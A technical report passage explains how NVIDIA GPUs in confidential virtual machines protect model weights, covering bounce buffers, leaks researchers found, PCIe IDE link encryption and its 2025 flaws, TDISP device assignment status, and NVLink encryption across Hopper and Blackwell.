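Most CUDA programs run unchanged, but features that rely on direct access to the CVM's or the GPU's memory may fail. For example, NVIDIA's August 2025 notes rule out host memory registration, which gives the GPU direct access to memory that a program has already allocated. In a CVM that memory is private, so the GPU can't access it directly.

The loss of GPUDirect RDMA, the direct path between network cards and GPU memory, matters more for large training runs. In confidential mode, the driver has to decrypt outgoing data in the CVM, and software there has to encrypt it again for the network. For an 800-gigabit card at full speed, both steps together would take about 50 processor cores, each processing 4 GB/s.

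Some copies between host memory and CUDA arrays, which store data in a special layout, also fail, because the GPU might have to rearrange the data during the encrypted copy. Programs can't share GPU memory with graphics software such as Vulkan. In August 2025, NVIDIA also didn't support the Multi-Process Service, which lets several programs share a GPU efficiently, or CUDA's calls for timing work on the GPU, though it said it might support them later.

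### What the researchers found unprotected

For *Demystified*, Gu and colleagues tested H100s with one GPU per CVM, using driver versions 550.54.15 and 570.86.15. They added logging to NVIDIA's open-source drivers and read shared memory from the hypervisor, as a dishonest administrator could. They reported no case of weights or other user data in plaintext but found several leaks of information about the GPU's activity.

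The clearest leak is in the messages that the driver and the GSP exchange to manage the GPU. The contents are encrypted, but the headers and a table of memory addresses are not. The table starts at a page boundary and its first entry is its own address, so an attacker can easily find it by checking one number every 4,096 bytes until one matches the address where it is stored. Each header shows how many queue slots its message fills, and an attacker can often infer the kind of command when the message fills more than one.

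The 2026 paper by Gu and colleagues adds that an attacker could repeat, reorder or skip commands by changing the queue's read and write positions, but it doesn't demonstrate a harmful result. If this channel counts IVs the way the copy engines do, a repeated or reordered command should fail its tag check, so a crash seems more likely than a wrong answer.

SEC2 can decrypt but not encrypt, so its semaphores are in plaintext and the host can forge them. The pointers in its command queue are also unprotected, so an attacker could point SEC2 to their own commands. SEC2 would reject those commands because they would lack a valid authentication code. The 2025 paper therefore treats this as a denial-of-service attack, which NVIDIA's threat model excludes. The 2026 paper describes the same weakness as more serious, with a loss of confidentiality and a partial loss of integrity.

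Forged semaphores might matter more when SEC2 wipes freed memory, because the driver could then treat an unfinished wipe as complete. However, SEC2 can also reset the GPU, which deletes the session keys and wipes the GPU's memory before the host can read it.

The researchers also timed 4,394 transfers between the driver and the GSP. Transfers of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer than those of 8 to 256 bytes, so an outside observer could roughly estimate sizes from timing. They then read the GPU's whole 16 MB window of control registers from the host. In normal mode, 7.94 percent of the fields returned a non-zero value, compared with 0.02 percent in confidential mode. NVIDIA has not published what the 1,042 fields still readable in confidential mode contain, so outsiders can't tell whether they are harmless.

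The group reported its findings to NVIDIA. Someone trying to steal weights could learn from these leaks when the GPU is active and roughly what it is doing, but not the weights themselves.

### Encrypted payload, unencrypted link

With the bounce buffer, NVIDIA encrypts the payload (the data that software sends) but not the PCIe link itself. Every PCIe packet still has a readable header, which includes the packet's type, its length and often a memory address. A technician with a bus analyser can read these headers and any payload that software hasn't encrypted, such as SEC2's queue pointers.

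This makes the protection depend on many separate pieces of software. Gu and colleagues identified six types of data path between a CVM and a GPU, each with its own way of moving data. NVIDIA's developers had to decide what to encrypt and what only to authenticate for each path, and the leaks come from fields they left out. Encryption built into the link would cover every packet's payload, whichever program produced it.

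Payload encryption has the advantage of keeping data encrypted all the way from the CVM to the GPU's copy engine, including in shared host memory and any PCIe switch along the way. If NVIDIA encrypted only the link and left plaintext in the bounce buffer, the hypervisor could read the weights from memory, even though a technician couldn't read them from the wires. The hypervisor can still copy the ciphertext from the buffer, so an attacker doesn't need physical access to the server to record it for later analysis.

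## How does PCIe link encryption (IDE) work?

Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE) is an optional part of the PCIe standard that puts AES-GCM circuitry into the ports at both ends of a link. The sending port encrypts each packet and the receiving port decrypts it, so the processor doesn't have to encrypt transfers in software. Replacing the bounce buffer also requires TDISP, which relies on IDE to protect data on the link.

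PCI-SIG added IDE to PCIe 5.0 in late 2020 and to PCIe 6.0 in early 2022, according to Synopsys' *Protecting Data over PCIe & CXL in Cloud Computing*. CERT/CC, a US center that coordinates the disclosure of security flaws, instead says in *Vulnerabilities identified in PCIe Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE) protocol specification* (2025) that IDE was introduced with PCIe 6.0. IDE is optional, so a chip can support either version of PCIe without it.

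*Compute Express Link™ (CXL™) Link-level Integrity and Data Encryption (CXL IDE)*, a 2021 slide deck by Intel engineers Makaram and Harriman, lists the attacks that IDE should stop. An attacker might use an interposer to read, change, inject or replay packets, or might swap a trusted device for another. Denial of service is out of scope. The slides are mainly about CXL, a standard that runs over the same wires as PCIe and follows PCIe's IDE rules for ordinary device traffic.

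### Inside one packet

A PCIe packet that writes to memory starts with a header that gives its type, length and destination address, followed by the data. IDE encrypts the data, puts a prefix before the header and adds a tag at the end. The table shows the fields in the order they are sent, for links that don't use PCIe 6.0's flit mode.

| Field | Size | Encrypted | Covered by the tag |
|---|---|---|---|
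| Framing and sequence number | 4 bytes | No | No |
| IDE prefix | 4 bytes | No | Yes |
| Header | 12 or 16 bytes | No | Yes |
| Data | Up to 4,096 bytes | Yes | Yes |
| Plaintext checksum (optional) | 4 bytes | Yes | Yes |
| Tag | 12 bytes | No | – |
| Link checksum | 4 bytes | No | No |

The header stays readable because switches use it for routing. The sender still authenticates it by feeding the prefix and header into GCM's running sum before the ciphertext blocks. If an attacker changes one bit of the address, the tag check fails, just as it would for a change to the data.

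The receiver uses the prefix to determine how to process the packet. The prefix contains the number of the stream, which is one encrypted connection between two ports. According to Cadence, which sells tools for designing and testing chips, it also has a K bit that selects one of two sets of keys. An M bit shows whether the packet carries a tag.

Both ports count in step, so the packet doesn't need to carry the IV. In the CXL version described by Makaram and Harriman, the IV consists of a 4-bit code for the type of traffic, 28 zero bits and a 64-bit counter. PCIe's key messages also set a 64-bit starting value, which suggests that PCIe uses the same layout. A 64-bit counter will practically never run out, so IDE should avoid the IV exhaustion that affects Protected PCIe mode.

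IDE sends 96 bits of the 128-bit tag that GCM produces. For a packet with 256 bytes of data, a forgery would pass with a probability below 2⁻⁹¹. The optional plaintext checksum instead catches faults in the encryption circuitry. The sender computes it before encrypting, and the receiver checks it after decrypting.

IDE works between PCIe's transaction layer, which forms packets, and its data link layer, which delivers them. The data link layer keeps a copy of each encrypted packet and resends it if the receiver finds an error. A resend repeats the same ciphertext and never puts new data under an old IV, so an attacker who forces resends gets nothing new.

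The receiver checks the link checksum before the tag, so electrical noise leads to a resend rather than a security error. An attacker can forge the link checksum and sequence number because neither uses a key, but the forged packet still has to pass the tag check.

### Why writes, reads and replies have separate counters

PCIe has three classes of packet. Posted requests, which are mainly memory writes, get no reply. Non-posted requests, such as memory reads, need a reply, called a completion. When a GPU's copy engine fetches weights from host memory, it sends non-posted requests, and the weights come back in completions. When it saves a checkpoint to host memory, it sends the weights in posted writes.

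Packets don't always arrive in the order they were sent. Suppose two devices have filled each other's buffers with read requests, and neither can process them until it has sent some writes or completions of its own. If those had to wait behind the blocked reads, both devices would wait forever. PCIe's ordering rules therefore let writes and completions overtake reads. Intel's *Receive Buffer Reordering* gives avoiding deadlock as one reason for these rules.

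With a single IV counter, the tag check would fail whenever one packet overtook another. For example, if packet 8 overtook packet 7, the receiver would use IV 7 on packet 8. IDE therefore splits each stream into three sub-streams per direction, one for each class of packet. Each sub-stream has its own key and counter, and packets within it must stay in order.

Because each sub-stream has its own counter, however, the counters don't detect reordering between sub-streams. PCIe normally forbids reads and completions from overtaking earlier writes, because programs rely on those writes having arrived. For example, a GPU might write two blocks of results to host memory and then send a completion that marks the job as finished. If an interposer holds back the second write but lets the completion through, every packet is still in order within its own sub-stream, so every tag passes verification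 and the host uses old data in place of the second block.

IDE catches this by counting writes. *Secure Stream Protocol For Serial Interconnect*, a patent application, describes a counter of the posted packets sent since the last non-posted request or completion. In the example, the GPU's port puts the number 2 in the completion's prefix. The host's port has received only one write, so it gets a negative number when it subtracts two, and it reports an error. A port that has only writes to send reports its count in separate sync messages.

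### Link streams and selective streams

Many servers have PCIe switches between the host and its GPUs. With link IDE, each stream covers a single hop between two directly connected ports. A switch decrypts each packet, chooses the output port and re-encrypts the packet with the next hop's keys. Because the switch handles plaintext, it has to be inside the trust boundary.

With selective IDE, a stream runs from the host's port to the device, and switches forward its packets unchanged. The switches don't have the keys, so a compromised one can at most copy ciphertext, as Synopsys' *TEE Device Interface Secure Protocol (TDISP) for PCIe and CXL* points out. That makes selective IDE the better choice for protecting model weights.

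Link IDE is better than selective IDE at exposing a malicious switch inserted into the connection, because two ports that expect to be directly connected will fail to set up a link stream through it. A single link can carry both types of stream, and the maximum is eight link streams and 256 selective streams.

A port with selective streams also has to select which packets to encrypt. Cadence describes registers that list the address ranges for which encryption is mandatory. Packets to other addresses may cross the link in plaintext, so a wrong entry could expose data even if the encryption itself works correctly.

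Both types normally leave the whole header readable on the wire. An optional mode, partial header encryption, hides the lower part of the address. Its four settings encrypt the address from bit 2 up to bit 17, 25, 33 or 41. An eavesdropper can still locate each access to within 256 KiB with the narrowest setting and 4 TiB with the widest. Switches on a selective stream's route need the upper bits, so the widest setting will not suit every server. The packet's type and length stay readable with every setting. Synopsys includes this mode in the IDE circuitry it sells for PCIe 7.0.

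### What the extra bytes cost

Consider a write with 256 bytes of data, without flit mode. A 64-bit address makes the header 16 bytes long, and the framing, sequence number and link checksum take another 8. A user guide from Intel confirms the size of the header and gives the prefix a 4-byte slot. Without IDE, the data's share of the packet is

256 / (256 + 24) = 91.4%

IDE adds a 4-byte prefix and a 12-byte tag:

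256 / (256 + 24 + 4 + 12) = 86.5%

On a PCIe 5.0 link at 64 GB/s, IDE lowers the data rate from 58.5 to 55.4 GB/s, about 5 percent. The plaintext checksum, if the ports use it, adds another 4 bytes and lowers the share of the link's bandwidth that carries data to 85.3 percent.

Ports can recover most of the loss by aggregation, in which consecutive packets of the same sub-stream share one tag. The limit is eight packets, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *New Age Solution For Data Integrity And Authenticity*, and a receiver that gets more than eight without a tag treats this as an error. Each packet still needs its own prefix, but its share of the tag is only 1.5 bytes:

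256 / (256 + 24 + 4 + 1.5) = 89.7%

Small packets suffer most, as the same calculation shows for other sizes.

| Data per packet | Without IDE | One tag per packet | One tag per eight packets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 bytes | 72.7% | 61.5% | 68.4% |
| 128 bytes | 84.2% | 76.2% | 81.3% |
| 256 bytes | 91.4% | 86.5% | 89.7% |
| 512 bytes | 95.5% | 92.8% | 94.6% |
| 4,096 bytes | 99.4% | 99.0% | 99.3% |

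When a GPU reads weights from host memory, they arrive in completions, whose headers are only 12 bytes long, so the shares at 256 bytes are about one percentage point higher. Aggregation adds delay, because the receiver can't check any of the packets until the tag arrives. Eight packets of 256 bytes take 36 nanoseconds to cross a PCIe 5.0 link, compared with 5 nanoseconds for one.

PCIe 6.0 and later versions use flit mode at their highest speeds. A flit is a fixed-size block of 256 bytes, with 236 bytes for packets and 20 for link management, checksums and error correction. Faster signalling causes more bit errors, and fixed-size blocks make those errors easier to correct.

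IDE still encrypts packets rather than flits. The fields from the 4-byte prefix move into a header extension of the same size, and the tag remains 12 bytes. For 256 bytes of data with a 16-byte header, data takes up 86.8 percent of the link without IDE, 81.9 percent with one tag per packet and 85.0 percent with one tag per eight packets. The relative loss is about the same as on older links.

### How the ports get their keys

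Linux developers divide the setup into two jobs. Williams (2025), in *[PATCH v4 07/10] PCI/IDE*, describes one as configuring the stream in both ports and the other as loading keys into them. Together with authentication, the process runs as follows:

1. The host contacts the device through a mailbox in the device's PCIe registers, authenticates it with SPDM and agrees on keys for a protected session.
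2. Software sets the stream's number, type and address ranges in both ports.
3. Trusted software on the host sends the stream's keys to the device inside the SPDM session. Each key-programming message names the stream, port, direction, sub-stream and key set. It also contains a 256-bit key and the 64-bit starting value for the IV, as the open-source code of CHIPS Alliance's *IDE_KM* shows. A complete stream needs six keys, for three sub-streams in each of two directions.
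4. The trusted software loads the matching keys into the host's port.
5. It tells both ports to start using the keys and sets the bit that enables IDE. A port has to be ready to decrypt before its partner starts to encrypt.

The hypervisor must not control the fourth step, because if it chose the keys, it could decrypt anything an interposer recorded. *ACAI* (2023), a research design for connecting accelerators to Arm's confidential virtual machines, allows only a trusted monitor to configure the host's port. The monitor sets new keys every time it attaches an accelerator to a virtual machine.

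Each port can hold two key sets, so it can change keys without stopping traffic. Software loads new keys into the idle set, and the sender flips the K bit when it starts using them. Every encrypted packet carries this bit in its prefix, so the receiver can detect exactly where the change happens.

Software doesn't always refresh keys. Xu Yilun's March 2026 proposal for Linux hosts with Intel TDX, quoted by Tian (2026), in *[PATCH v2 30/31] coco/tdx-host*, sets up selective streams but has no key refresh. By the earlier bound on key wear, a run of a few weeks loses little by keeping its keys, but a longer run would benefit from a refresh.

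### When a check fails

A wrong tag moves the stream from its secure state to an insecure one. According to Cadence, a wrong plaintext checksum or an error in the write counters has the same effect. In the CXL version, according to Makaram and Harriman, the receiver then drops the data, logs an error and discards all later encrypted traffic until the link resets. The device also has to erase its secrets or block access to them. The reset deletes the keys, so the host has to set up the connection again.

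This gives an attacker only one attempt at a forgery before the keys change. But it lets anyone with a suitable interposer stop a training run by altering a single packet and correcting its link checksum. A saboteur might do this, but someone who wants to copy weights has little reason to, since it would draw attention to the tap.

### The flaws disclosed in December 2025

On 9 December 2025, CERT/CC published three flaws in the IDE specification itself. Each can make a receiver accept old or misplaced packets that it should reject, but none breaks AES-GCM. The Hacker News (2025) names the flaws and the four Intel employees who found them.

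The Forbidden IDE Reordering vulnerability (CVE-2025-9612) gets around the protection against overtaking. Intel's *Platform Security Guidance* says that reads can overtake writes in certain circumstances, so a receiver may process stale data.

Completion Timeout Redirection (CVE-2025-9613) involves the transaction tag, a number that matches each read request to its completion and is unrelated to the AES-GCM tag. Suppose a port sends a read with tag 5, the read times out, and the port reuses tag 5 for another read. If the old completion then arrives, the port may accept it as the answer to the new read, according to Cybersecurity Help's *Multiple vulnerabilities in PCI Express (PCIe) Base Specification documentation* (2025). AMD's *PCIe Specification Issues* (2025) adds that the data could end up in the wrong security context, possibly another customer's CVM.

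Delayed Posted Redirection (CVE-2025-9614) can occur when a device moves from one security context to another. A write from the old context may still be in transit, and if the ports neither flush it nor change the keys, it can take effect in the new one. Flushing is difficult because posted writes get no reply. Xu, in *[RFC PATCH 19/30] vfio/pci*, a discussion of Linux's device-assignment code, notes that PCIe has no generic way to detect when a single write has finished.

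Intel (2025) and AMD both rated all three flaws 1.8 out of 10 (Low) on version 4.0 of CVSS, the standard severity scale. Intel rated them 3.0 on version 3.1. The US cybersecurity agency CISA rated the reordering flaw 5.1 (Medium) on version 3.1, according to MITRE's *CVE-2025-9612* (2025). Intel assumed a complex attack by someone with high privileges on the machine, whereas CISA assumed a simple attack that needs no privileges.

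Both ratings assume local access to the system, but CERT/CC also lists physical access to the link as a way to exploit the flaws. The ratings therefore don't fit a technician with an interposer very well. The technician could attack without an account on the machine, but would need equipment that can hold back chosen packets at full link speed.

The flaws threaten a training run's integrity more than the secrecy of its weights. Stale weights or gradients could corrupt the run without being noticed. To steal weights this way, an attacker would need them delivered to a context the attacker controls, which is harder when one developer has the whole server.

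PCI-SIG drafted a correction to the PCIe 7.0 ordering rules, due to appear in versions 6.5 and 7.1, and CERT/CC says PCIe 5.x systems can use it too. This is presumably the fix Intel calls IDE Escort. For the other two flaws, Intel refers to new implementation guidance in the specification. CERT/CC advises manufacturers to apply Erratum #1 to PCIe 6.0 and users to install firmware updates. CERT/CC also warns that operating systems may not detect an attack, because IDE works below them.

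Intel listed Xeon 6 processors with P-cores as affected, and AMD said in December 2025 that its EPYC 9005 series might be. CERT/CC lists NVIDIA as not affected but does not say why. This is possibly because NVIDIA's confidential modes still relied on the bounce buffer rather than on IDE. Of the 25 organizations on CERT/CC's list, 19, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, had the status "unknown", so customers of those clouds have to ask whether their servers have the fixes.

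## How does TDISP let a GPU use a confidential machine's memory, and is it available?

A CVM can use TDISP, the TEE Device Interface Security Protocol, to check a device before giving it access to private memory. (A TEE, or trusted execution environment, is a hardware-protected area such as a CVM.) The CVM can check which device is at the other end of the PCIe link, how the hypervisor has configured it, and which virtual machine it serves. Encrypting the link doesn't provide these checks. The hypervisor still assigns devices and sets their registers, so it could connect the CVM to the wrong card or change a GPU's settings halfway through a job. PCI-SIG published TDISP in 2022 as an optional addition to PCIe.

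### The parties

The TEE security manager (TSM) runs on the host, outside the hypervisor's control. It configures the hardware that keeps each CVM's memory private and takes the device through each step of the assignment. In AMD's design for SEV-TIO, its support for TDISP, the AMD Secure Processor, a small processor on the CPU chip, does this job (AMD, 2023). On Intel's processors, the TDX module, which manages the CVMs, does it.

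The device security manager (DSM) is the TSM's counterpart inside the GPU. It reports the GPU's identity and firmware and locks the GPU's settings. The CVM receives a TEE device interface, which can be a whole device or a virtual function (a slice of a device that looks like a separate device to software). When a device has virtual functions, the host's driver keeps the main function for management, and TDISP forbids that function from weakening the virtual functions' protection, according to Synopsys. NVIDIA's confidential modes assign whole GPUs, so in a training cluster the interface would presumably be the entire GPU.

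The hypervisor also takes part, although the CVM doesn't trust it. It decides which virtual machine gets which GPU, and it carries messages between the two security managers because the host software controls the GPU's mailbox registers. In AMD's design, the Secure Processor writes a request, the host software puts it in the mailbox and brings back the reply, and this repeats until the command is complete. The SPDM session encrypts and authenticates these messages, so the hypervisor can delay or discard them but can't read them or change them without detection.

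TDISP's protection depends on the DSM working correctly, because it alone enforces the lock on the GPU's side. Synopsys warns that many chip designers have never had to build a secure environment like this into a device. Attestation can show which firmware the GPU is running but can't show that the firmware is free of flaws.

### The four states

Each interface is always in one of four states.

| State | What it permits | Ways out |
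|---|---|---|
| Unlocked | Host software can change any setting. Ordinary virtual machines can use the interface, but it can't access private memory. | A lock request leads to the locked state. |
| Locked | The CVM inspects the settings. The interface can't read or write host memory. | A start request leads to the run state, a stop request to the unlocked state and a forbidden change to the error state. |
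| Run | The CVM and the device exchange data through private memory. Security settings stay locked. | A stop request leads to the unlocked state and a fault to the error state. |
| Error | The interface can't access private memory. | A stop request leads to the unlocked state. |

The locked state prevents the hypervisor from changing settings while the CVM inspects them. Otherwise, the hypervisor could show the CVM a safe configuration and then replace it.

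### Assigning a GPU, step by step

AMD describes the whole sequence, and Makhija (2025), in *Verification of PCIe's TDISP for Device Interface Security*, gives the names of the messages.

1. **Authenticate.** Host software finds a TDISP entry in the GPU's capability registers and tells the TSM. The TSM and the DSM open an SPDM session, using the GPU's identity key, and agree on a protocol version.
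2. **Start IDE.** The security managers use that session to set up keys for a selective IDE stream between the processor's port and the GPU.
3. **Lock.** Host software configures the interface and asks the TSM to lock it. The TSM sends LOCK_INTERFACE_REQUEST, and the GPU's reply contains a nonce, a random number for one use.
4. **Verify.** The CVM obtains three things through the TSM: the GPU's certificate chain, an attestation report with measurements of its firmware and settings, and an interface report.
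5. **Accept.** If the CVM is satisfied, it tells the TSM to let the GPU into its private memory.
6. **Run.** The TSM sends START_INTERFACE_REQUEST with the nonce from the third step, and the interface starts working.

The nonce makes a start request valid for only one locking of the interface. If the hypervisor caused the interface to be unlocked, altered and locked again after the inspection, the GPU would issue a new nonce and reject a start request that used the old one.

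The interface report lets the CVM detect an attack that the other two documents would not reveal. Software controls a GPU by writing to its registers, which the processor presents as a range of memory addresses, and the hypervisor chooses that range. A hostile hypervisor could map the registers in the wrong order, leave gaps between them, or map some of the addresses to another device, which would then receive the CVM's commands. The GPU would still produce a genuine attestation report, so the CVM compares the addresses it has been using with those in the interface report.

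In AMD's design, the Secure Processor then marks each of these pages as validated. If the hypervisor later changes the mapping, the hardware clears the mark, and the CVM's next access to that page causes an exception instead of reaching the wrong device.

The hypervisor can take the GPU back at any time, even if the CVM has stopped responding. The GPU must erase the CVM's data before it returns to the unlocked state, so that the next customer can't read model weights left in HBM.

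### What forces the error state

A locked or running interface enters the error state when something changes a setting its security depends on. AMD gives the example of the base address registers, which determine where the GPU's own registers appear in the host's address space. Manufacturers can add other conditions that trigger the error state. A failed tag check also triggers it, because the IDE stream the interface relies on becomes insecure.

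Makhija also lists a TDISP_ERROR message, which a device sends when it can't accept a request, for instance because the nonce or protocol version is wrong. The message only reports the failed request, and the interface may well stay in its current state.

The error state protects the weights but interrupts the training run. The GPU stops, the host has to unlock it (which erases its data), and the assignment starts over.

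### How the processor recognizes a trusted packet

One IDE stream can carry packets from several functions of a device, including those that the host's driver controls. A valid tag proves that a packet came from the device at the other end, but not that it belongs to a CVM. TDISP distinguishes these packets with the T bit in the IDE prefix, which is 1 for packets between a CVM and its running interface and 0 for the host driver's packets. The AES-GCM tag covers the prefix, so an interposer can't change the bit unnoticed. *[PATCH 5/7] PCI/TSM*, a proposed change to Linux, explains that the two security managers block T=1 packets while the interface is locked.

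The processor still has to determine which CVM's memory the GPU may use. Every PCIe request carries a requester ID, which identifies the function that sent it. AMD's design adds a Secure Device Table that links each ID to a CVM. Only the Secure Processor can write to this table. When a GPU requests a page of host memory, the IOMMU, which translates device addresses, looks up the ID in the table. It translates the address and then checks a second table, which records the owner of every page. The request succeeds only if the page belongs to the same CVM. Another device can't gain access by copying the GPU's requester ID, because it doesn't have the stream's key.

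### What changes without the bounce buffer

A running GPU can fetch a weight shard directly from the CVM's private memory. The processor's memory controller decrypts the shard with the CVM's memory key, the PCIe port encrypts it again with the IDE key, and the GPU's port decrypts it on arrival. The driver doesn't have to encrypt data or copy it into shared memory, so Nertney and Mandakolathur expect higher performance.

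TDISP also exposes less to the hypervisor. According to AMD, with a bounce buffer, host software can see all communication between a CVM and its device, including access to the device's registers. Gu and colleagues found headers that the hypervisor could read and semaphores that it could forge. If NVIDIA moved these into private memory, the hypervisor could no longer read or forge them.

Direct access requires the CVM to trust the GPU more. With a bounce buffer, compromised GPU firmware can read only what the driver sends it. With direct access, it can read every private page that the CVM has opened to it, possibly including data unrelated to the job. AMD's design reduces this risk by letting the CVM supply its own page tables for the device, so the driver can expose only a few buffers. The CVM also sends commands to the IOMMU without going through the hypervisor, so when it withdraws a page,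 it can make sure that the IOMMU has discarded the old translation.

### Which parts are ready

TDISP works only if the system has every part in the table below. If any part is missing, the data goes back through the bounce buffer.

| Part | What it has to do | Latest public status |
|---|---|---|
| GPU | Run a DSM and lock its own settings | Hardware support in Blackwell (August 2025) |
| Intel processor | Provide TDX Connect | Hardware support in Xeon 6, waiting for software (about late 2025) |
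| AMD processor | Provide SEV-TIO | Firmware interface at revision 0.91 (July 2025) |
| Arm processor | Provide Arm's device assignment | None on NVIDIA's list for confidential containers (May 2026) |
| PCIe switch, if there is one | Forward IDE packets unchanged | None on the same list (May 2026) |
| Linux kernel | Set up the link on the host and accept the GPU in the CVM | Support for Intel hosts under review (March 2026), support still incomplete (June 2026) |
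| Hypervisor | Carry messages, map registers and take the GPU back | No TDISP version on NVIDIA's list (May 2026) |
| NVIDIA driver | Use private memory directly | Bounce buffer still in use on the B300 (June 2026) |

Nertney and Mandakolathur name the B100 and B200 as the GPUs that can use inline encryption, and they don't mention any Hopper GPU. It is less clear whether Rubin can use it. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* includes Rubin among the platforms that support confidential computing, but that could mean either method.

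Intel's side looks the most advanced. *Confidential AI with GPU Acceleration*, by Ferron-Jones and Middleton, one from Intel and the other from NVIDIA, describes Xeon 6 and NVIDIA's confidential computing as "architecturally prepared" for TDX Connect "as the ecosystem software matures". The article is undated, but it describes a system based on Ubuntu 25.10, so it probably appeared in October 2025 or later. For immediate use, it recommends a system with an older, fifth-generation Xeon and a bounce buffer. It reports that Alibaba, ByteDance, Google and Oracle already run this kind of system in production. Intel describes bounce buffers as a "stepping stone" until TDX Connect is available.

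AMD published its SEV-TIO design in March 2023 and warned that products might not match it. Its *SEV-TIO Firmware Interface Specification* (2025) was still at revision 0.91 more than two years later, which suggests that details could still change. The EPYC 9005 series probably has the necessary link encryption, since AMD named it as possibly affected by the IDE flaws of December 2025. However, NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms*, which lists the parts validated for version 1.0.0 of its Confidential Containers architecture, includes only two older AMD generations, Milan and Genoa.

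Arm calls its equivalent RME Device Assignment. ACAI, a design for Arm CVMs, is research rather than a product. NVIDIA's Grace processors use Arm cores, so Arm support would matter to its customers. But Grace connects to its GPUs over NVLink-C2C, and a protocol for PCIe wouldn't automatically protect that link.

Support for IDE doesn't guarantee support for TDISP. Synopsys notes that PCI-SIG changed parts of IDE when it introduced TDISP, so chips with an earlier IDE design may need revision. Any PCIe switch on the route must also be able to forward selective IDE streams, a capability Nertney and Mandakolathur call IDE flow-through. A buyer would have to ask the server's manufacturer whether its switches support this.

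### Whether a customer can turn it on

In August 2025, every supported confidential mode used a bounce buffer, according to the driver notes NVIDIA published that month. NVIDIA's white paper from the same month can give the wrong impression. In describing the confidential modes, Nertney and Mandakolathur write in the present tense that TDISP and IDE can replace the bounce buffer, given a compatible processor, a Blackwell GPU and "supported firmware and driver releases". But they don't name any such release, and they later place inline encryption "in the future".

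The white paper also presents a mode with up to eight Blackwell GPUs in one CVM as currently supported, whereas the driver notes allowed only one. In *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a customer with eight GPUs in a CVM reported that NVLink didn't show up and was told that an upcoming release would enable it on the B200. A user later confirmed that eight-GPU B200 systems worked with a 590-series driver. So NVIDIA can sell a chip with a security feature months before it releases the software needed to use that feature, and the same seems to be happening with TDISP.

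More of the missing software is outside NVIDIA's control this time. The proposed Linux change described above would let a CVM lock, accept and unlock a device. Accepting the device moves its interface to the run state and marks the interface's register ranges as encrypted. The change provides only the mechanism, so other software has to decide whether to accept a particular GPU. The host's kernel also needs separate code for each processor maker, and Xu Yilun's code for setting up IDE on Intel TDX hosts was still a proposal in March 2026.

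TDISP doesn't appear in NVIDIA's list for Confidential Containers, current in May 2026. The list specifies host kernel 6.17 or later and QEMU 10.1 "+ Patches". QEMU is the program that runs the virtual machines, so NVIDIA relied on modified hypervisor software even for the modes it had validated. The list includes Granite Rapids, the code name for Xeon 6, so a customer could have a validated processor designed for TDX Connect but no validated way to use TDX Connect with the GPU.

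In the most recent direct evidence, from June 2026, Verma and Drean tested eight B300 GPUs with Intel TDX and NVIDIA's driver 595.71.05 and found that data still went through a bounce buffer. They expect TDISP to remove much of the overhead once the surrounding software supports it, and they cite the Linux kernel as an example of software that didn't yet. They also expect NVIDIA to build some workarounds for the bounce buffer into later drivers, which suggests they don't expect a replacement soon.

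As of June 2026, a customer could buy a Blackwell GPU and a Xeon 6 that were both designed for TDISP, but NVIDIA had not publicly documented a supported way to turn it on. A large cloud company with its own kernel and hypervisor might have it working before such documentation appears, under a private arrangement. A buyer offered such a system can check the claim by asking for the exact driver version, confirming that its release notes list a mode without a bounce buffer, and requesting the GPU's interface report from inside a running CVM.

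## How is NVLink protected inside an eight-GPU server?

During training, most copying happens between GPUs, and inside a server these copies go over NVLink. Neither the bounce buffer nor TDISP protects them, because both cover only the PCIe path between the processor and each GPU. On NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs, Protected PCIe mode leaves NVLink traffic in plaintext and treats the switches as trusted. Blackwell GPUs encrypt what they send over NVLink, so the CVM doesn't have to trust the switches.

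### Why Hopper leaves NVLink in plaintext

NVIDIA could have encrypted NVLink on Hopper with the copy engines, which already contain AES hardware for PCIe transfers. NVIDIA's *Introduction*, a page about the software that attests a server in Protected PCIe mode, describes this alternative. A copy engine on the first GPU would encrypt the data before it entered NVLink, and one on the destination GPU would decrypt it, so the switches would handle only ciphertext.

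But programs often don't use NVLink this way. A program running on one GPU can read or write another GPU's memory directly, sometimes a few bytes at a time, much as it uses its own GPU's memory. With copy-engine encryption, it would have to collect the data in a buffer, start a copy and wait for the other GPU to decrypt the result. According to NVIDIA, using a copy engine adds constraints and latency, which may slow some workloads.

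Bandwidth was probably a problem too. To fill a PCIe 5.0 link, a GPU's copy engines have to encrypt a total of 64 GB/s. Hopper's NVLink carries 450 GB/s each way, so to fill it, each of the eight logical copy engines in an H100 would have to encrypt about 56 GB/s, nearly as much as the whole PCIe link carries.

NVIDIA made Protected PCIe mode generally available with its r570 driver and listed the removal of NVLink encryption as a change "to improve performance". The release was probably in early 2025, since *Deployment Guide for Confidential Computing* (Nertney, 2026) dates its multi-GPU instructions to February 2025. In the announcement, NVIDIA also told customers that they don't need to trade performance for security. A reply in *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, more candidly calls the mode "an explicit tradeoff between performance and security",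 made to meet customer demand.

### How Protected PCIe mode works

The mode requires an air-cooled server with eight Hopper GPUs and four NVSwitch chips. Nertney's guide and NVIDIA's announcement together give this sequence:

1. An administrator on the host puts all eight GPUs and all four switches into Protected PCIe mode. The setting survives reboots and power cycles.
2. The hypervisor assigns all twelve chips to one CVM.
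3. Inside the CVM, the driver agrees on keys with each GPU. The CVM's administrator starts Fabric Manager, the NVIDIA program that sets up routes through the switches.
4. A verifier checks the configuration of the switches as well as the GPUs.
5. The GPUs start work. The driver encrypts what it sends them through the bounce buffer, but they send each other plaintext.

The main justification for leaving NVLink traffic in plaintext is that no other customer shares these links. All eight GPUs belong to one CVM, so NVLink carries only that CVM's data, between GPUs it has already attested. Fabric Manager runs inside the CVM, which should keep the hypervisor from changing the routes. Attestation should expose a switch with altered firmware. NVLink also stays on one board in these servers, so an intruder has no external NVLink cables to tap.

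This justification fails if even one GPU on the board belongs to someone else, which is why NVIDIA doesn't allow a mixture of modes. According to NVIDIA's *Introduction*, either all the GPUs are in Protected PCIe mode and belong to one CVM, or all are in single-GPU confidential mode, where each can have its own CVM. In single-GPU mode, a firewall in each GPU blocks the others from reaching its protected memory over NVLink. In Protected PCIe mode, the GPUs have to accept each other's traffic, so a flaw in one GPU or switch could expose data from all eight.

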